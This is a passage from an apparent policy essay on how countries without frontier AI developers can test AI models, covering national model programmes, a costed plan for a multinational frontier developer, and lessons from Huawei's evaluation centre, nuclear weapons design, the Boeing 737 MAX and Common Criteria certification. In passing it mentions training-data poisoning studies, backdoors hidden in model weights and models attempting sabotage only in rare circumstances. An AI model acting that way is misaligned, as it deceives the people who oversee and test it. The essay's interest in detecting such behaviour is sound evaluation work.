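India's aims are mainly practical. Woodward and Rogoyski describe government-supported models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for use in health care and education. In July 2026 NII signed a research agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the BharatGen foundation, but the agreement covers mathematical reasoning and scientific uses of AI rather than security.

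National programmes also remain tied to foreign companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United States Studies Centre points out that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested in national AI, but none has produced a model that performs as well as the leading American or Chinese ones.

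### The price of reaching the frontier

Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, while training the best model keeps getting more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's best model would take about an eighth of the computation in two years. But the cost of the leaders' final training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and two more years of that growth would make it about 12 times as high. A determined country can therefore match last year's best model, but it will fall behind again unless its spending keeps rising.

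Leicht estimates that a group of countries would need about $500 billion over four years to create a frontier developer. He suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he thinks no single country could afford it or withstand American pressure.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275 billion to $300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
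| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies or parts of them | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items come to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Computing is the largest item because researchers need chips for experiments, their own AI agents, and the final training run. Leicht expects the project to need less computing power than an American company for serving users, but perhaps more for research, because it would train and study models for years before it had many customers.

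His staff would include seven founders, 150 senior researchers and about 3,000 other technical employees. He budgets about $10 billion for the senior researchers, but even at $8 million a year each, the top of his range, they would cost $4.8 billion over four years. The difference is about 1% of the total, and he says he intends his figures to show only the order of magnitude.

Most of the staff would have to come from existing frontier developers, because these hires would bring those companies' unpublished methods with them. Leicht compares this to a largely legal form of industrial espionage. Even the most ambitious plan for building advanced AI therefore starts with hiring people who already know how to build it, and a testing institute can hire such people too, on a much smaller scale. Leicht warns that such hiring may become less useful as companies divide up their secrets so that each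 employee knows less. That would also make it less useful for testing institutes.

Leicht has serious doubts about his own plan. The United States could refuse to sell the chips. The group could threaten to withhold equipment that American chip companies need, but that would use up bargaining power it might have used to negotiate access to American models. Washington could also offer individual members a better deal to leave. At first the project would depend on foreign AI agents for much of its programming, and the companies that own them might not want to help a competitor.

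Leicht thinks the project might have a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well. The project would then need enough paying customers to keep up with the next models, and governments might have to push their own industries to use its model. He invites sceptics to read the essay as showing that the idea could never work, and expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

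Leicht also argues against building a cheaper model that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, a weaker model won't replace them. If it keeps selling access, buying is cheaper than building. This is a strong argument about supply, but it doesn't settle whether building a weaker model would help a country learn to test AI. Leicht accepts that such a model has some uses, such as working with private data a government doesn't want to send abroad.

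### The case for a national model

Australian supporters of a national model mostly worry about dependence. After Donald Trump promised to remove "woke" ideas from American models, Simon Kriss, the adviser quoted earlier, asked in The Nightly whether Australians wanted AI based on an American president's values. Ian Langford, an academic and former senior army officer, called digital infrastructure a blind spot in the country's defence. He wanted data centres in Australia, government support for new companies, and better training for the people who would work in them.

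A country might reasonably accept these arguments even if building a model taught its testers nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, so Europe, though an ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a warning to Washington that allies will build expensive duplicates if they can't trust its promises. But a national AI model would need constant replacement, unlike Galileo, which duplicated a technology that changes slowly.

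Kriss's concern about values is also a reason to train a model, but perhaps not from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language or special purpose costs less than $10 million. The adapted model might keep some of the original developer's choices, and someone would have to test for them.

### Negotiating access and preparing to lose it

The United States Studies Centre accepts that national model programmes can improve a country's skills and give it more choice, but doubts that Australia could catch up with American companies. It recommends spending on areas where Australia has more to offer, such as critical minerals, data centres and specialised AI training data, instead of on a frontier model. It also suggests that Australia could ask Washington for a system that lets security agencies and vetted organisations use models the public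 can't, as an alternative to simply giving trusted allies priority.

Negotiating for access would be much cheaper than Leicht's project, but it depends on American goodwill, as Britain's AISI found in September. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating while preparing to lose access.

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek promises about AI supply like the ones countries make about energy and defence supplies, including published reasons for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model on computers in their own country and practise switching to it. They recommend keeping copies of the weights because a country that only has an account with a company hosting the model can lose that service as easily as any other.

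Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the parts that money can buy. Computers to run models for the government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing AI systems independently and training people to run and adapt them would together cost tens of millions a year. Small countries could share computers, as European countries already do with some supercomputers. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to give skilled people reasons to stay, and to make sure AI spending doesn't crowd out basic security such as installing updates.

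Open-weight models are an uncertain fallback. The United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones, according to reports in July. The largest models also need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a ministry that has saved the weights but lacks the hardware can't do much with them.

### What else the money would buy

A country that mainly wants to assess AI can get much more testing for its money by paying for testing directly. The main training run for the larger Apertus model used about 6 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the whole 72-model poisoning study 34 times. Renting that much computing power would cost $18 million to $27 million. The same money would employ between 51 and 77 testers for a year, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee.

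Secondments may be a better way to gain builders' experience. If each cost as much as a technical employee, a country could place ten people at frontier developers or foreign institutes for $3.5 million a year. The secondees would see methods that a small national project doesn't use and keep up the conversations that Collins found important. But a developer has to agree to take them and might not give them access to its training runs, whereas a national model project at least guarantees that someone in the country will train a model.

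Leicht's project would cost far more. The same institute thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year. At that rate, the project's $500 billion would fund almost 1,500 such testing bodies for four years. Even the smallest item in his budget, $3 billion for foreign AI agents, would fund one for more than 35 years.

These comparisons somewhat understate the value of national models because they leave out benefits that a team of testers wouldn't provide. Ticino gets translations from Apertus, and Singapore gets a starting point for its own model. A country that wants a model for such reasons can also gain some security knowledge at little extra cost by planting documents in the training data, saving copies of the model during training and letting its testers work with the engineers. The Swiss team did the first two. The comparisons matter more for a government that builds a model mainly to learn how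 to judge other people's.

Money also can't replace permission to test a model early. A country would have to find those 77 people too, which may be harder than finding $27 million.

### Promoting a national model and judging it

A national model may make testers more skilled but less independent, because they may depend on the ministers who paid for it or work alongside the engineers who built it.

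In Japan, building models and testing their safety can overlap closely. In October 2025 Sekine invited researchers and companies to help create a national set of AI safety tests "from the standpoint of developers" (translated from his Japanese slides). The safety group at NII's model-building centre paid for the work in the first financial year, and Japan's AI Safety Institute was to pay from April 2026. This brings people who know models well into testing, but some of them may help write the questions used to score their own models. Moving the budget to the institute and keeping the final test questions secret, as planned, should reduce that problem. Sekine also says that users, rather than developers, must ultimately decide what counts as safe.

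One of the group's earlier comparisons shows why outsiders should check such results. The group trained a 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp model on AnswerCarefully and other safety examples, then reported that the model was much safer and more useful than models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true for Japanese questions, but the group was comparing its own model with its rivals' models and had written many of the examples its model learned from.

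The conflict would be much greater in Leicht's project. Each government would appoint a senior politician who believed in the project to handle all communication with it, supported by a team like the one that became Britain's AISI. These governments would also own the developer, be its main customers and perhaps press private companies to use its models. An official who wanted to delay an unsafe release would put part of a $500 billion investment at risk.

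None of these examples, however, shows a national institute softening its findings to protect a national model. Most of the models a small country needs to assess are foreign, and its testers have no stake in a foreign model unless it competes with the national one. Apertus and LLM-jp are also far less capable than frontier models, so a lenient report on either would probably do less harm.

Britain may soon provide a better test. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the government is investing £500 million in domestic AI companies, and that a group of British firms is using a public supercomputer to train a national open-weight model, due for release in late 2026. AISI could examine that model as thoroughly as it examines American ones and publish the results. It could also ask a foreign institute to test the model separately.

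## Lessons from telecoms, nuclear weapons, aircraft and software certification

Governments had to judge foreign technology long before AI. British phone companies bought Chinese equipment, and airlines in countries that make no airliners fly American and European ones. The arrangements for judging these technologies have had years to succeed or fail, while most AI testing institutes are less than three years old.

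### Britain's Huawei centre

The Chinese company Huawei makes equipment for phone and internet networks. Britain had no manufacturer to rival it, and the government was uneasy about a Chinese company's role in such important networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for weaknesses in the products it sold in Britain.

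Huawei employed the staff of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. In June 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, rejected this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest, but thought the staff would lose access to Huawei's code and engineers if they left the company, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He wanted GCHQ to lead in appointing senior staff, auditors to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering, and a new Oversight Board to oversee the centre.

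HCSEC could read Huawei's source code, take its equipment apart, build copies of British phone companies' networks and question the designers. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), HCSEC's 38 staff used this access to complete 39 product evaluations in 2018, and they told the phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. Many were serious, and some were as basic as default passwords.

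The staff compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts connections, in four different versions, plus 304 partial copies. The newer one had only six full and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe commands for copying data in memory. But on a circuit board that handled outside connections, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying commands used unsafe versions. Programmers had sometimes given an unsafe command the name of a safe one, and the oversight board suspected that some of them were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

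HCSEC reported in 2016 that Huawei kept poor track of its code and tools. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work confirmed the problems across its products. The Oversight Board's deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, and the board's members agreed the 2019 report unanimously, so the findings are hard to dismiss as British hostility to a Chinese company.

HCSEC's findings are strong evidence that people can find serious faults in a technology their country doesn't make. However, its staff had presumably written plenty of software, even if they had never designed a base station. Their closest equivalent in AI is probably a tester who has fine-tuned models but never trained a frontier one.

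### Why the Oversight Board gave only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* told the government that Britain had done enough to reduce the risks from Huawei. The board's 2018 *Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance", and the board repeated this in 2019. The board blamed Huawei's engineering, not the testers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, considered HCSEC's staff world-class.

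HCSEC could give only limited assurance, partly because it could not show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Equipment runs a binary, which a computer produces from the source code. HCSEC wanted to produce the binary itself and check that it was equivalent to the one Huawei supplied. Huawei provided four products for a trial, but its process for building software was so disorderly that HCSEC could not make the method work at any useful scale. AI testers who reach a model through an online service have a similar problem, because they can't be sure that customers get the same model with the same safeguards.

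The board also had little confidence that Huawei would improve. It asked for a plan to repair just one product, the base station, and found the plan inadequate even after giving Huawei more time. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software, but had not explained what it would do. HCSEC knew only about the products it had examined, and NCSC expected new faults in the others.

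NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but this doesn't rule out sabotage, because a deliberate flaw can look like a careless one. Backdoors are harder to find in an AI model, because no one can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) was more positive about repairs, stating that during 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported and eight of its software builds passed the binary check. But the overall quality of Huawei's software had not improved to the level NCSC expected. The testers had been better at getting individual faults fixed than at changing the habits that produced them, and AISI could easily have the same experience with jailbreaks.

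American sanctions made HCSEC's work harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business, including HCSEC, on a trade blacklist, which reduced the centre's productivity. Huawei and NCSC agreed in November 2020 to move the centre into a separate company. The United States had tightened its rules again in May 2020, and NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying some products because it feared that it and HCSEC could no longer judge them well enough. As with AISI in September 2026, an American decision limited what skilled British testers could do, although HCSEC was testing Chinese products.

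Britain also had legal power over the phone companies. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* describes an order that banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks and required companies to remove existing Huawei equipment from them by the end of 2027. The government drew on the NCSC's technical analysis. A country can therefore act on an assessment without power over the foreign manufacturer, as long as it can tell its own companies what they can buy.

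### What nuclear weapons designers know

The argument that a country must build a technology to judge it is stronger for nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing these weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They say that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

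MacKenzie describes the history in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the article. Physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well by early 1943. The first plan for the American laboratory at Los Alamos called for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

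Later programmes took longer, even when they had help.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

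The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet team a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb, but the team still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. Engineers hired from a large AI developer may have similar gaps.

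The figures reflect more than the difficulty of design. Each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had more money or greater urgency than others. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union despite its contact with the original designers, partly because other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

Most of this history is about making weapons, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers who had to assess them. The computer models left out important physics, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it, so they needed to know when to trust the models. In the late 1980s, factories sent designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. New designers took about five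 years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write down what he knew in a secret textbook but found the subject "too dynamic".

These interviews are the best evidence from an older technology that building something teaches people to assess it. Some of the designers interviewed were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the value of their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small changes could cause failure. Simpler bombs may require less judgement.

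Judgement also mattered because tests were scarce. A nuclear test was expensive and politically sensitive, and the explosion destroyed the nearest instruments almost at once. AI testers can repeat an exercise a hundred times and change one detail each time, so they can measure many things that a weapons designer had to judge from experience. Builders' experience probably matters more for behaviour that testers can't easily reproduce, such as sabotage that a model attempts only in rare circumstances.

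The argument about uninvention also applies to countries that train national models. If a country trains one model and then lets the team break up, it will probably lose much of what the engineers learned, even if they documented their work well.

### Inspecting weapons without owning any

After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors, including specialists from nuclear-armed states, examined Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in great detail. According to MacKenzie, Iraq had collected published research and relevant computer programs, and bought furnaces that could cast uranium, a press for shaping explosives and cameras fast enough to study an implosion. Much of this equipment has other uses, so it helped to have inspectors who knew what a weapons programme needs.

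This supports the claim that builders know things other inspectors may not. But the inspectors worked for international bodies, so countries that had never built a bomb also benefited from their findings. Countries without AI developers could likewise pool their efforts and borrow people who have worked at an AI developer.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most countries from making nuclear weapons, so they can't give their inspectors experience of designing them. No treaty stops Australia from teaching its testers to train AI models. The inspectors in Iraq also had to be let in because Iraq had just lost a war, an advantage that AI testers lack.

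Norway has no nuclear weapons, but in 2007 it began working with Britain to design inspections that could check whether a country has dismantled a warhead. According to a workshop report by the UK-Norway Initiative, this was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had met to discuss the tools such checks would need. Inspectors must become confident that the warhead is gone without learning how to make one, because learning that would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

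The UK and Norway practised with fictional scenarios (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). They worked partly on "managed access", which means letting inspectors into a sensitive place while keeping its secrets hidden. By 2016 the UK-Norway Initiative reported concrete progress without transferring any information that could help spread nuclear weapons. An article from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, presents Norway's experience as proof that countries without nuclear weapons can take part in verification. NTI also helps lead a partnership of 25 countries whose experts have twice practised verifying the dismantlement of a warhead.

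Britain and Norway made progress on checks that protect secrets much more dangerous than an AI developer's. Their work is useful evidence about access, because a common objection to outside testing is that it would expose the developer's secrets.

Norway's example is weaker evidence about skill, because Norway worked with a friendly nuclear power and no one was trying to hide a real warhead from it. Checking that a weapon no longer exists is also very different from judging how well it would work. The closest task in AI might be checking that a company has withdrawn a dangerous model, or that it is running the version testers approved. A country could do that without being able to estimate the most that the model can do.

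### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States builds airliners, and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was for decades the leading authority on whether they were safe. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* puts the death toll at 346.

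Software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, played a central part in both crashes. Boeing had designed it for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more forceful. The FAA's own later review (2021) listed several safety problems, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

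The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and some of its own staff who had not worked on the Boeing 737 MAX, to review how it had approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the FAA had authorised Boeing to do many of the checks on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate work like this, and the reviewers did not think it unsafe if the regulator supervises it properly.

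The FAA, however, knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The office that supervised Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of important parts of the aircraft. Boeing did not consistently update its safety documents as MCAS changed. A description of the software also disappeared from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand MCAS. The reviewers also heard that the Boeing employees who made checks for the FAA were under undue pressure.

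The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest of the older cases in which closeness to the builder harmed judgement. It also shows that a regulator does not automatically learn what companies in its country know. Boeing's engineers understood the plane's MCAS flight-control software far better than the FAA did, and the FAA lacked the specialists and information to catch up.

HCSEC's staff also worked for the company whose products they judged, but they criticised it severely. The difference may be who controlled the work. NCSC had the final say over which products HCSEC examined, phone companies received the results directly, and outside auditors checked HCSEC's independence every year. Boeing's employees checked an aircraft their employer wanted to sell, on behalf of a regulator that could not follow all their work. If AI developers let evaluators work inside their laboratories, as Amodei proposes,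 governments should care more about who appoints the evaluators and who sees their findings first than about where they work.

Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft. China grounded it the day after the second crash, in Ethiopia, and Singapore, Australia and the EU did the same before the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019. Singapore and Australia make no large airliners, but grounding an aircraft after two similar crashes takes much less expertise than finding the fault beforehand.

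European and Canadian regulators later carried out their own reviews and let the MAX fly again about two months after the FAA did, with some extra conditions. Europe and Canada both have aircraft manufacturers, so their reviews don't show what a country without any could do. The joint review doesn't show this either, because experts from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates worked on it alongside experts from Brazil, Canada and the EU, and the published findings don't show who contributed what. The team spent two weeks going through Boeing's documents and found many weaknesses in the approval process. It also admitted that it lacked the expertise to judge whether maintenance crews' training was adequate.

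A country that relies on American tests of American AI models takes the same kind of risk that foreign regulators took with the Boeing 737 MAX. It needs at least a few people who can read an assessment critically and ask what the testers left out, as a nuclear operator does to be an "intelligent customer".

### Certificates that other countries accept

An international agreement called the Common Criteria lets countries share security tests of computer products. Licensed laboratories test a product, a national body issues a certificate, and the other members recognise it. The Common Criteria website lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them.

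Whether a country issues certificates or only accepts them has little to do with whether it builds the products. The issuers include Malaysia, Norway and Qatar as well as the United States and Japan. Finland, the home of Nokia, only accepts certificates, and so does Israel, which has a large computer security industry. Britain stopped issuing them in October 2019. NCSC's *Common Criteria* explains that few developers wanted British certificates and that running the scheme was no longer a good use of NCSC's resources. New Zealand stopped in 2022, while Poland and Qatar started in 2023, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Cost and demand evidently influence whether a country issues certificates.

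Members of the Common Criteria agreement accept one another's certificates only within limits. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that they recognise certificates for the less demanding levels of testing, or for somewhat more demanding ones if the product meets requirements the members have jointly agreed. A country can also decline to recognise a certificate in some cases, such as when recognising it would conflict with the country's own laws. A government that joined a similar agreement for AI would probably still want to make its most sensitive judgements itself.

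Certificates can also give false confidence. In some security chips made by the German company Infineon, the time a calculation took varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker with physical access to a device could use these differences to work out its secret key and copy the device. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. Outside researchers found it by studying a similar chip that they could program themselves, then using what they learned to attack the real product. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency had certified some of the affected products, which needed updated software and new certificates.

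Outsiders had therefore found a flaw that both the builder and its home country's certifier had missed. AI testers can use the same approach by developing an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on a closed one. The evaluations may still have caught many other flaws before the products went on sale, so this case doesn't show that they were useless.

AI would be harder to certify this way. A Common Criteria certificate confirms a developer's claims about a product's security features, so the developer has to know what those features are. Frontier models have no comparable specification. An agreement could start with something narrower, such as accepting another institute's word that it ran a particular test correctly on a particular model version.

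### How the pace of AI and the lack of rules limit the comparisons

HCSEC aimed to evaluate each Huawei product at least once every two years. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. Anthropic produced four versions of Mythos between April and December 2026, so an institute that worked at HCSEC's pace would still be testing the first.

The speed of AI development gives builders an advantage because they know about each new model first. But it also means no one has had ten years to learn to judge AI agents, whereas weapons designers had that long with bombs. A tester who has spent two years breaking into AI systems may have about as much relevant experience as anyone at an AI developer.

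Assessors in the older fields also had more rules to work from. HCSEC could count how often Huawei broke its own coding standards. The FAA had detailed regulations, although parts of the MAX only had to meet rules dating from the first 737's approval in 1967, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that an aircraft with complex systems could comply with every rule and still be unsafe. AI testers have far fewer agreed rules and often have to decide for themselves what to test and how bad a result is. They therefore need more skill than someone working through a checklist, and developers can more easily dispute their findings.

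AI is easier to assess than aircraft in one respect, because an AI company can give several institutes access to the same model on the same day, while Boeing can't send a prototype to every regulator. If their results differ, the institutes can compare their methods and find out why, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama 3.1.
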